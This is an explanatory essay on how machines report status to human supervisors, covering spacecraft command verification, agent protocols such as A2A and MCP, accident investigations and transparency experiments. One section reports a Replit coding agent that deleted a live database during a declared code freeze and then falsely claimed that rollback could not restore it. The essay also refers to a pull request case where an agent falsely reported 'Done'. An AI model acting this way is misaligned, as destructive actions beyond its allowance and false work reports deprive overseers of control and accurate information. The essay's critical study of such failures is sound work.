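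Suppose a ground team sends a command to open a valve. The onboard software that routes the command might check that it isn't corrupted, that its destination exists and that the device there is switched on. If a check fails, the software discards the command and sends a report of failed routing. If the checks pass, the program at the destination decides whether to accept the command, for example by checking that the necessary service is available. The program then tries to start executing the command, which fails at this stage if the valve address is unknown. It can report progress on a longer job, and its last report covers completion. The success reports for acceptance, start, progress and completion are numbered 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the matching failure reports are numbered 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each report identifies the command it answers. A failure report also includes a code for the reason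 and any data that the mission's designers thought would help explain it.

The spacecraft sends success reports only if the team requested them in the command. It sends most failure reports regardless, though designers can have it hold progress failures for the final report. Sending fewer reports saves capacity on the radio link but makes silence ambiguous again. If the team requested no success reports and hears nothing, the valve command may have succeeded, may still be running, or may never have reached the spacecraft. When the team requests all of them, the last one to arrive shows how far the command got.

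A "completed" report may also confirm only that a command was sent. For an on/off device such as a valve, the standard requires the onboard service to pass the command to the device's address, so the report may not show that the valve moved. Confusing the two has contributed to serious accidents elsewhere. The pull request case involved a similar confusion. A careful team would check a reading from the valve itself.

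The spacecraft also reports events unprompted, such as failures, self-test results and activities it started itself. Each report is graded as informative or as low, medium or high severity. The grade is part of the message's type number, so software on the ground can pick out serious reports without reading their contents. Engineers have to declare every event in advance, with an identifier, a grade and any accompanying data. Operators therefore don't have to guess what a report means, but the spacecraft can't report an event that nobody declared.

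On spacecraft with the optional controls, a ground team can switch off the reports of a particular event, for example to reduce the load on the onboard computer. ECSS points out that other onboard functions may react to the same reports, and would then stop reacting. A later shift might not know which reports are off, so a spacecraft can offer a list of them. It also keeps a count of the events detected at each severity grade. If the high-severity count has gone up and no report has arrived, the team has a reason to ask for the list.

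The standard therefore fixes the stages and grades and leaves the rest to each mission. ECSS describes it as a "menu" in which every service is optional, and leaves protection against unwise commands to each mission. A draft revision that ECSS (2024) released for public review changes the approach to verifying commands, among other things. *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (Bourdoux, Mevi and Peña Hidalgo, 2025), a talk at the European Space Agency in October 2025, still described the update as upcoming.

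### Four tones from Deep Space 1

All these reports take up time on large antennas and the attention of the people who read them. NASA engineers tested a way to save both on Deep Space 1, a spacecraft launched in October 1998 to try out twelve new technologies. According to *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, by DeCoste, Finley and colleagues, the idea came from plans for a low-budget mission to Pluto. The spacecraft would assess its own health and, instead of routinely sending its measurements, send one of four radio tones to show how urgently it needed attention.

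| Tone | Condition | When the ground team should make contact | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything works as expected | No need | |
| Interesting | Something happened, but it isn't urgent | When convenient | A device reset itself to clear an error |
| Important | The craft could get worse or lose data | Within a certain time | Memory nearly full |
| Urgent | A critical part has failed and the craft can't recover alone | Immediately | The ion engine's swivel mount is stuck |

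The spacecraft puts the energy of its radio signal into a pair of tones, one on each side of the main frequency, and the spacing between them identifies the message. JPL's *Beacon monitor operations*, a short account from the NASA laboratory that ran the experiment, compares each message to a single note on a musical instrument. The receiver only has to recognize which of four notes is present, and it can add up many one-second samples until a faint note stands out. A small antenna can therefore detect the message, usually in 15 minutes or less.

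These grades are better defined than syslog's because each one specifies what the ground team should do. DeCoste and colleagues insist that a tone is in effect a command to the ground, not a small amount of telemetry (the measurements that a spacecraft normally sends). They worried that people who thought of it as telemetry would find it easy to argue for sending a little more, and the savings would disappear.

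If the tone indicates that contact is needed, the team schedules a session with a large antenna, and the spacecraft sends a summary of what has happened since the last session. The summary includes the number of alarms, detailed measurements from around the time of each one, and occasional readings from every sensor to fill the gaps. The supervisor therefore gets a very short message first and the details on request, much as Sheridan and Hennessy recommended.

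In the flight tests, engineers checked whether receivers could detect the tones and get the messages to the flight team, measured the limits within which this worked, and tested whether the onboard software selected tones according to its assessment of the craft's health. They tried the system on two radio bands. DeCoste and colleagues report that the flight validation succeeded, which met a condition for using the beacon on a planned mission to Jupiter's moon Europa. The managers of Deep Space 1 also adopted the beacon for the craft's extended mission to reduce costs. Success here means that the system worked as designed, but tests on a single spacecraft can't establish how often the software would send "nominal" when something was wrong.

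Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues expected savings from fewer transmissions, less data in each one, and less routine analysis by ground staff. A full telemetry session takes four to eight hours of antenna time. A 15-minute tone check takes at most a sixteenth as long and uses a smaller antenna. The total saving depends on how often a tone indicates that a full session is needed, and the designers hoped that a spacecraft could go about a month without one.

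The beacon could also reduce some risks. An ion engine pushes very gently for months. If it stopped just after a scheduled session, the team might not find out for a week or more, which could be long enough for the craft to miss its target. Frequent tones would cut the delay to a few days or less.

The four tones can't indicate what has gone wrong, and "important" means that the team should make contact within a certain time but doesn't specify how long. A missing tone has at least three possible explanations: the beacon is off, the antenna isn't pointing at Earth, or a fault has stopped the signal. The most serious weakness is that the team must rely on the spacecraft's assessment of itself. An engineer reading ordinary telemetry might notice a strange value that the onboard software had missed, but an engineer who receives only a "nominal" tone has no readings to check.

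### Early languages for software agents

Syslog, MAVLink and the space protocols were designed for particular machines, but in the 1990s researchers tried to design languages that software agents of any kind could use to talk to one another about any subject. The best known were KQML (the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and FIPA-ACL, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body. Both label each message with a performative, which identifies what the sender is doing, such as asking, telling or requesting.

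FIPA-ACL had some useful features for status reports. An agent that received a request could agree or refuse, and could later report that it had done the job or failed. These steps are close to the stages in the ECSS standard. The agent could also reply "not understood" and give a reason. This reply alerted the sender to what Clark and Brennan would call a failure of grounding, when the sender might otherwise have taken silence for acceptance.

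FIPA-ACL was also meant to define what the performatives mean. An agent may "inform" another of something only if it believes the statement and intends the other to believe it too. Nobody can check this sincerity rule by reading the message, because it concerns the sender's beliefs and intentions. The rule also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. The agent in the pull request case might have followed it, if it makes sense to say that the agent believed anything.

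*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu et al., 2026), a survey of protocols for AI agents, explains why these languages faded. Each subject that messages covered needed its own vocabulary, so developers had to write ontologies, formal lists of the terms in a domain and the relations between them. Ontologies took a lot of work to maintain, worked badly when anything unexpected came up and fitted poorly with the way programs came to communicate over the web. If two agents shared an ontology, their supervisor could have known fairly precisely what their messages meant, but few people outside research ever had such agents.

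### Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol

Language models removed the need for a hand-written ontology, because they can handle requests in ordinary language. Developers still needed a standard way to connect agents to other software. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, mainly to connect AI applications to tools and data sources. Google followed in 2025 with the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent hand a task to another, even if different companies built them.

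In A2A's 2025 specification, a task's state can be submitted, working, waiting for input, waiting for authorization, completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The agent doing the work sends an update when the state changes, and may add free text and the files or other results it has produced. The program that assigned the task can check its current state, supply missing input or request a cancellation. That program is often another agent, so what a human supervisor sees depends on what that agent passes on.

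"Input required" is the most useful of these states for a supervisor. It means that work has stopped until someone answers, and because the protocol has a separate state for this, the machine's question doesn't get lost in a long report. A "completed" task can't be restarted, so a supervisor who disputes the result has to open a new task that refers to the old one.

MCP's messages mostly concern single steps. When an application asks a tool to do something slow, it can attach a label to the request, and the tool can then send progress messages with that label. Each message gives a number, such as 30 files processed, and can add a total and a short text. The number must rise with each message, which makes a progress bar easy to draw. But if a tool has reported 30 files and then has to redo ten, it can't report 20 and can only explain the setback in the optional text.

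Log messages in MCP's 2025 specification use syslog's eight severity levels. An application can set the lowest level it wants to receive and can cancel a request that is taking too long. But a tool's messages cover only the tool's part of the work. If a test tool reports that it has run all 225 tests, the developer still can't tell from that message whether the agent has finished the task.

Yuan and colleagues compared 18 protocols, including A2A and MCP, with human conversation. They divide communication into three layers: getting a message across, agreeing on its form, and agreeing on what it means. Most of the protocols handle the first two well and offer little for the third. Software can check that an A2A or MCP message has the right fields in the right places, but not that the two sides interpret it the same way. Their example is a request to "Book a flight to Springfield". A human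 travel agent would ask whether the customer meant Illinois or Massachusetts. The protocols deliver the request correctly but have no built-in step for asking that question.

An agent can still ask, since A2A has a state for it, but the protocol doesn't require it to ask or define when it should. Yuan and colleagues find that developers put such rules into their prompts (the instructions they write for a model) and into the code around the agent. A supervisor can look up what state 5 means for a drone, but usually can't look up the rules in another company's prompt for when its agent should finish a task.

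"Completed" can mean different things, just as "Springfield" can. One developer's agent might send it after uploading a fix, and another's only after confirming that the live service runs the new version. Both messages would pass every format check. The survey examines the protocols' designs but doesn't measure how often such differences cause trouble, so they could be less harmful than they look when one team builds both agents. They are probably most harmful between companies, where a common protocol is most valuable.

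A general protocol can't reasonably be expected to define completion for every possible task. The ECSS standard doesn't either, and leaves each service to determine when a command has finished. But a spacecraft has a limited set of services, and its engineers document how each one works before launch. A developer can connect an agent through A2A without documenting what the agent has to achieve before it sends "completed".

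### Who decides that a task is complete

A drone changes its state from "active" to "critical" according to a rule that a programmer wrote, such as switching when the radio link has been lost for a certain time. The rule may be bad, and a broken sensor may make it give the wrong result. But an engineer can read the rule, test it, and expect the same result from the same readings.

The line between rules and judgment is somewhat blurred. Deep Space 1 already had some alarm limits that a statistical network had learned from normal sensor readings, rather than ones an engineer had chosen. But the network supplied only the limit. Ordinary code compared the reading with it, and an engineer could look at both numbers afterwards.

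With an AI agent, some states still come from rules like these. The software around the model can set "working" when it starts the model and "failed" when the program crashes or runs out of time. But "completed" often depends on the model's own judgment that nothing remains to be done. In a simple design, the software sends it when the model stops calling tools and writes a final answer. "Input required" may also depend on the model, which has to detect that something it needs is missing. These states can look equally reliable to a supervisor, even though some rest on much better evidence than others.

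Putting a judgment into a fixed vocabulary may make it look more reliable without making it so, because people are used to status codes that report measurements, and a green "completed" on a screen doesn't show the hesitation that free text might.

Developers could program the software around an agent to send "completed" only after an independent check, such as querying the live service for its version number or looking at the pull request. The status would then be as reliable as the check, and people could read the rule behind it. This is easiest for tasks with a clear test and much harder for tasks like summarizing a long document, where the only check may be another model's judgment. In either case, the supervisor needs to know what the agent or its software checked. A2A allows a free-text explanation but doesn't require one, so "completed" may look the same whether the software checked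 the live service or the model just stopped.

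## What accident reports show about bad status signals

Some status signals confirm only that a command was sent, as an agent's "completed" sometimes does. This is an old design fault, and it contributed to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Official investigators of that accident, and of later ones involving a refinery, an airliner and a self-driving test car, worked out what the machine had shown, what its operators believed and what was really happening. A fifth case, from 2025, involves a coding agent, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

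### A lamp that showed the command

On March 28, 1979, the water that removed heat from one of the plant's reactors stopped flowing. The reactor's own cooling water heated up and expanded, and the pressure rose to about 100 pounds per square inch above normal. A relief valve opened to let out steam and water, as designed. It should have closed when the pressure dropped, but it stuck open, and the reactor kept losing cooling water.

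A lamp in the control room at Three Mile Island showed that the system had sent a valve the signal to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve was closed, and they didn't act on other readings that pointed to a leak. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the campaign group TMIA. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped through the valve and another outlet, more than a third of the cooling system's capacity.

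The operators also misread the effect of the emergency pumps because they believed the valve was closed. The pumps had started automatically to replace lost water at 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had learned to watch the water level in one tank, the pressurizer, and they feared that the whole system was filling up, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. For long periods water no longer covered much of the reactor core, which was severely damaged. The investigators concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. The lamp was therefore not the only cause of the damage, but it kept the operators from learning that the valve was open, which would have explained their other readings.

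The President's Commission on the accident found that the lamp had been added after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. Someone had evidently recognized that operators needed to know about this valve, but the lamp couldn't show its position. That may have been worse than having no lamp, since operators would then have had to work out the position from other instruments.

The lamp failed to meet one of the four requirements for a status report, sufficiency. It reported the signal accurately, but the operators needed to know the valve's actual position to decide whether to close a backup valve. Even a label reading "close signal sent" would have reminded them that they still had to check the position. A better panel would show the valve's measured position beside the command, so that operators could see when the two differed.

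### Alarm floods

More than 100 alarms went off early in the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two hours behind and at one point jammed. During design, the plant's engineering firm had recognized the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it.

On the morning of July 24, 1994, a lightning storm upset the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales, and the operators tried to keep part of the plant running. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, so they had reason to think a vessel was draining when liquid was collecting in it. The liquid eventually overflowed into pipework meant for gas, a pipe broke, and the escaping vapor exploded. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

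Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated the accident. Its short summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists inadequate maintenance of the plant and its instruments alongside the false valve reading. It adds that the control screens gave no overview of the process, that the number of alarms made the operators less effective, and that the operators should have shut the unit down.

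At Three Mile Island the lamp correctly showed the command and the operators drew the wrong conclusion from it, but at Milford Haven the display showed the wrong valve position. Replacing a command light with a position reading only helps if someone maintains the instrument. Each alarm may have been clear on its own, but together they were unreadable, because nobody can read and act on a new message every 2.4 seconds. The two faults made each other worse, because an operator with time to compare levels and flows might have noticed that the valve reading couldn't be right.

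Engineers later estimated how many alarms a person can handle. EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by a British association of industrial equipment users, suggests that an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable in normal running. In the ten minutes after a major upset, fewer than 10 should be manageable, 20 to 100 are hard to cope with, and above 100 the operators will probably stop using the alarm system. ISA-18.2, an American standard from 2009, uses similar figures and gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood. The rate at Milford Haven was 250 in ten minutes, or 125 for each of the two operators if they had divided the alarms equally.

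A plant can meet these limits and still serve its operators badly, because the limits apply to the number of messages and not their usefulness. An engineer could meet them by removing an alarm that operators need. ISA-18.2 partly guards against this by defining an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response. Engineers who follow it have to work out what the operator should do about each alarm, much as Deep Space 1's designers worked out what the ground team should do about each of its four tones.

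### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The speed readings dropped sharply, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their usual protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the plane climbed, slowed down and stalled.

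The stall warning, a synthetic voice with a cricket sound, ran continuously for 54 seconds. Then it stopped, although the plane was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute and its wings were meeting the air at more than 40 degrees. The warning relied on sensors that measure this angle and need enough airflow to work. To prevent false warnings, the designers had made the computers reject the angle readings whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, and the warning couldn't sound without a valid angle. Around half a minute later the pilot pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid again, and the warning came back.

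Silence from the stall warning could therefore mean that the plane wasn't stalled, or that the measured speeds were too low for the computers to tell. A pilot who trusted the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall, but any recovery required lowering it. It isn't clear that the pilots reasoned this way, since none of them mentioned the warning. The pilot at the controls seems to have believed at times that the plane was flying too fast. He said, "I have the impression we have speed," and reduced the engine power.

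The French investigators found several reasons why the crew might have missed or disbelieved the warning. A different alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. The fault screen listed many consequences of the lost speed readings but did not identify the cause. Two guidance bars had also disappeared from the pilots' displays and then returned, which probably made them look trustworthy. At times, these bars indicated that the nose should go up.

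The captain returned from resting at about the moment the stall warning stopped. The investigators thought that the warning's later starts and stops had made the situation harder for him to analyze, but that it was probably already too late to recover. The BEA, France's accident investigation authority, traced almost all the events that led to the crash to crew training and expectations, according to the aviation magazine Flying. The BEA also recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low airspeeds.

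The requirement at stake was accuracy, because operators also treat the absence of an alarm as information. The A330's stall warning had no equivalent of the −1 that MAVLink sends when a battery reading is missing. A separate indication that the warning was unavailable would have removed the ambiguity, but it would also have added another signal competing for the crew's attention.

### An alert two-tenths of a second before impact

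At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's own automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's data and video, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the sequence of events.

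| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Began looking down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
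| 1.2 | Recognized an emergency and held back braking for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel | Began steering |

At the car's recorded speed, the alert came about 12 feet before the impact. The system's design made it that late. When the system recognized an emergency, it held back braking for a second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over, but it didn't alert her when this delay began. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After that second, the system would brake if braking at its permitted maximum could still prevent a collision. If not, it sounded the alert and slowed down gradually. The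 operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, but the system alerted her only after it had calculated that it couldn't prevent the crash.

Volvo had built the car with a collision warning and automatic braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered Volvo's and Uber's systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, its warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and its brakes engaged 1.4 seconds before impact. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse.

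Volvo's warning alone might not have prevented the crash. About 19 minutes before the crash, Uber's system had alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had responded to Volvo's warning at the same speed, she would have been half a second too late, although an urgent alarm might have made her react faster.

A useful report would have had to come earlier, while the system was still uncertain. The system tracked an object for more than four seconds before it recognized an emergency. Each time it reclassified the object, it discarded the earlier positions, which were evidence that the woman was moving toward the car's lane. A human driver might have said that there was something on the left they couldn't make out, like the first officer Norman imagined commenting on a plane's odd behavior. Uber's system had no such message, and the tablet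 beside the operator showed the route and the car's movement.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. She had looked down toward the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and the investigators described her distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation. They listed Uber's failure to guard against that complacency as a contributing cause. The alert was readable and accurate, but it came too late for her to respond.

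### What a coding agent reported about a deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr. This account relies on press reports of statements by Lemkin and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, not on an investigation, so all of it is weaker evidence than the recorder data from Tempe or flight 447.

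Lemkin was several days into an experiment with the agent and had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing. It deleted the database anyway. According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by the news site LatestLY, the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback feature, which restores an earlier version of a project, couldn't restore the database. Lemkin then found that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

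Reports differ on whether the data was recovered. Fortune (2025) wrote that Lemkin recovered it manually. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, calls the loss permanent, which contradicts Lemkin's own account. The entry also states that the agent made up data to cover its error, but it labels its summary as AI-generated, so it adds little support for either claim. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes what appears to be Replit's documentation, which lists "any database changes" among the things a rollback covers. If that text was available at the time, the agent could have looked up the right answer.

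The agent's false statement breached the accuracy requirement on the point that mattered most for Lemkin's next decision. A supervisor who believed it would have stopped trying to recover the data, even though recovery was still possible. This differs from the pull request case, where the false "Done" hid the need for a correction.

Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin asked the agent to explain itself, it said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, asked to score the damage, gave it 95 out of 100. This confession is poor evidence of what happened. The agent wrote it afterwards, in response to questions that already assumed it had done wrong, whereas a flight recorder stores measurements as they occur. Like the claim about the rollback, the confession is a work report that needs checking against the execution log.

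Masad called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune, he announced automatic separation of test databases from live ones, improvements to rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent can't touch the user's code. NDTV reported that he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. The changes limit the harm that a mistaken agent can do and make it easier to undo. They are probably the quickest improvements to make, but they wouldn't stop an agent from giving its user a false account of the damage.

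### The limits of accident evidence

Investigators write accident reports after something has gone badly wrong, so nobody can calculate from these reports how often a type of signal misleads people, or whether it misleads them more often than another type would. Before the Tempe crash, for example, Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The data from the crash trip can't show how often, on the earlier trips, the system held back an alert and the operator braked in time, or the object turned out to be harmless.

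Status signals that work mostly go unrecorded. The alert that the Tempe operator answered in three seconds worked, but it appears in the public record only because the same trip ended in a death. Many other lamps, alarms and messages must have worked equally well without giving an investigator reason to describe them. Accident reports therefore make status signals look worse overall than they are, and offer few examples of good design to copy.

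Studying near misses helps correct this bias. In September 1977, the same kind of relief valve as at Three Mile Island stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators also interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because the water level in the pressurizer was rising. But the plant was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so the incident had no serious consequences. They had misunderstood the situation in much the same way as the operators at Three Mile Island, and the outcome depended largely on other circumstances. The French investigators also studied earlier flights that had lost their speed readings and found that other crews had tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false, which makes it harder to blame the crash on one unusually poor crew.

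Investigators often have to reconstruct what operators believed. On flight 447, the recorder stored the speeds shown on the left-hand display and a standby instrument, but not the speed on the right-hand display, which was in front of the pilot at the controls. The investigators had to infer what that pilot saw and thought from a few remarks and the movements of the controls. At Three Mile Island, much of the useful data came from a recorder that the reactor's manufacturer had installed temporarily for the plant's start-up and never removed.

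Each accident also had several causes, so it is hard to tell how much a better signal would have changed. The Three Mile Island investigators warned that technical fixes wouldn't be enough without changes in organizations and attitudes. Volvo's simulations are unusual in testing an alternative directly, but they mainly support automatic braking, which doesn't depend on anyone reading a report.

Hindsight distorts the picture further. An investigator knows which of the 100 alarms at Three Mile Island mattered, but the operators had to pick it out while all of them were sounding. The designers who kept the stall warning silent below 60 knots, and those who held back the alert in Tempe, were trying to prevent false alarms, which is easy to overlook after an accident. Milford Haven shows what can happen when a system sends its operators everything. A more sensitive warning might have saved the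 pedestrian in Tempe, but it might also have sounded so often on ordinary trips that operators learned to ignore it. Investigators can identify the missing warning from an accident, but not how many false warnings a different design would have produced. To compare the two designs fairly, researchers would have to give both to similar operators and include uneventful trips in the results.

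## Experiments with people supervising machines

Unlike accident reports, experiments can compare how similar people do the same task when only the machine's messages differ. Most of the experiments described here come from military research on unmanned vehicles, and many use a model that sorts a machine's messages by how much they explain.

### Three levels of transparency

Operators sometimes doubt a machine's actions because they can't tell what state it is in or why it is acting as it does. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed the SAT model of what a display should show operators. It builds on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which is a person's knowledge of a changing situation. Endsley divided this into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Each level of the SAT model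 supplies information for one of these.

Suppose a program that plans missions for several drones proposes sending one to look for a missing boat. Its message might contain the following at each level.

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present state, goal and plan | "Drone 2 will search the north bay for the missing boat. It has 70% of its fuel." |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | "Drone 1 is closer, but only Drone 2 has a camera that works in fog." |
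| 3 | Forecast and its uncertainty | "Drone 2 should arrive in 8 minutes and return with 25% of its fuel. Thicker fog could slow it down, but it is uncertain by how much." |

A supervisor who saw only the level 1 message might reasonably overrule the program and send the closer drone. Chen and colleagues discuss a display that prevents this mistake without text. The size of each icon shows how soon that vehicle could arrive, and a faint icon means the vehicle is poorly equipped for the task.

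Chen and colleagues suggest that in an emergency a message may need only the plan and its expected outcome, not all three levels. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defense research agency, reports that nobody had tested this.

Chen and colleagues didn't expect more transparency to always increase trust. A display that reveals a machine's weakness should make people trust it less. Lee and See argued that trust should match what the machine can do. Experimenters can test this by having the machine make some bad recommendations and counting how often people accept the good ones and reject the bad ones. They need both figures because someone who accepts every recommendation will score perfectly on the good ones. Experimenters usually measure overreliance by how often people accept bad recommendations.

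### Choosing between two plans

Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked college students to defend a simulated military base with a mixture of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a planning program recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the alternative. Participants had to consider the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and they also received four intelligence messages, two of which were relevant. The program was sometimes wrong to recommend Plan A.

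In the simplest condition, participants saw only the plan, such as "A1 sector search on friendly boat". The second display added the reasons for the recommendation in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart. The fullest display also listed what the program didn't know, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Bhaskara reports the results for the two fuller displays and the improvement over the simplest one. The remaining figures can be calculated from these.

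| What participants saw | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The reasons improved decisions about both good and bad recommendations. The statements about uncertainty made little difference to decisions about the good ones but helped participants catch many more of the bad ones. They therefore did more than make people suspicious, which would have led participants to reject more good recommendations too. Participants took about the same time to decide in every condition and reported similar workloads.

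Participants also expressed more trust in the program's suggestions with the fullest display than with the simplest. This result is harder to interpret because the program was no more reliable with the fullest display. The acceptance and rejection rates are better evidence that the display helped.

The uncertainty statements alone may not have produced the last improvement. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) describe the fullest display as also adding forecasts. Stowers and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with three types of message: reasons only, reasons with a forecast, and reasons with both a forecast and a statement of uncertainty. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, participants again did best with the fullest messages and reported no extra workload, but this time they took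 longer to decide.

Bhaskara is more cautious about this experiment. An early account lacked the statistics needed to tell whether chance could explain the differences in accuracy. Participants also gave the display that showed uncertainty the lowest ratings for usability. They may have disliked a display that helped them, which would be a problem for any company that chooses designs by asking users which they prefer.

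The wording that Stowers and colleagues used is worth copying. In one message, they warned that nobody could tell how long a search would last and that the agent "assumes that the man will be found quickly". A supervisor who knows that the man is hiding can see at once that the plan rests on a bad assumption. A message that gave the program's confidence in its plan as 80% wouldn't have helped the supervisor notice this.

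The way a number is expressed can also affect how large a difference looks. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, while the same change expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold improvement. They found the research on displaying uncertainty inconclusive overall, but several experiments favored ranges or graphics over a single number. In a simulated air traffic task, Bass and colleagues (2013) found that showing the range of likely error around an aircraft's speed and heading worked better than giving the program's probability estimate. Also showing the aircraft's projected path didn't make people significantly more accurate.

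### An extra detail that made supervision worse

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that adding a little more explanation could cancel the benefit of the initial explanation. They analyzed results from 60 people with an average age of 21, recruited through a university in Florida. Each participant supervised a convoy of three vehicles moving through a simulated town while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from a commander.

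A program called RoboLeader recommended six route changes in each of three missions, and two of the six were wrong. Icons on a map marked possible hazards on the planned route, and the commander sent messages saying whether a hazard was real or had cleared. Participants who noticed these messages could catch a wrong recommendation by comparing it with them. Messages meant for other units served only as a distraction.

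The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog. The last group saw the reason and how long ago RoboLeader had received the information, such as one, four or six hours.

| What participants saw | Bad recommendations accepted, out of 6 | Correct decisions, out of 18 | Trust score, from 12 to 84 |
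|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 14.1 | 58.6 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 15.7 | 54.4 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 14.7 | 61.6 |

Participants given no reason for the recommendations accepted 54% of the bad ones, about the rate expected by chance. Of the eight people who accepted all six bad recommendations, six were in this group. Adding the reason reduced the rate to 19%, but adding the age of the information raised it again to 44%. Both differences were statistically significant. The differences in total correct decisions were smaller and less certain, partly because most participants handled the good recommendations well whatever they were shown. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 12 out of 18.

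The trust scores did not match the quality of the decisions. The group that saw the age of the information trusted RoboLeader significantly more than the group that saw only the reason, but accepted more than twice as many bad recommendations. A developer who chose between the two displays by surveying users' trust would have picked the wrong one.

Wright and colleagues think the extra detail did harm because it was ambiguous. If a report of fog is four hours old, the fog may have cleared or may last all day. Participants who received RoboLeader's message had to work this out while doing several other things. The uncertainty statements in the two base-defense experiments were much easier to use because they stated the uncertainty directly. The ambiguity explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The researchers could have done so by adding a group that was told the report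 was old and the fog might have cleared.

In another experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants information about hazards on both the planned route and the alternative. This time, RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on how often people accepted bad recommendations. The age of the information still seemed to encourage complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. People whose questionnaire answers suggested a low tendency toward complacency did better with the reasons than people with a high tendency. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues conclude that the reasons seemed to harm the more complacent people more than they helped anyone.

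Comparing the two experiments suggests that an explanation is most useful when it gives the supervisor new information. In the original experiment, participants learned from a reason such as fog which hazard to look for in the commander's messages. Participants in the later experiment already had a fuller map, so they had less to gain from an explanation.

### The pattern across other experiments

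The largest review here is by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They searched three databases, found 1,575 different papers, and kept 17 that reported suitable experiments. About half of those 17 were military. The results depended on what the participants had to do.

| Participant's task | Studies | Performance | Situation awareness | Workload |
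|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the machine's proposals | 6 | Usually better at telling good from bad | Measured in one study, with mixed results | No change |
| Supervise and step in when necessary | 5 | Mostly better | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower or unchanged |
| Only monitor | 6 | Rarely measured | Mixed | Mixed |

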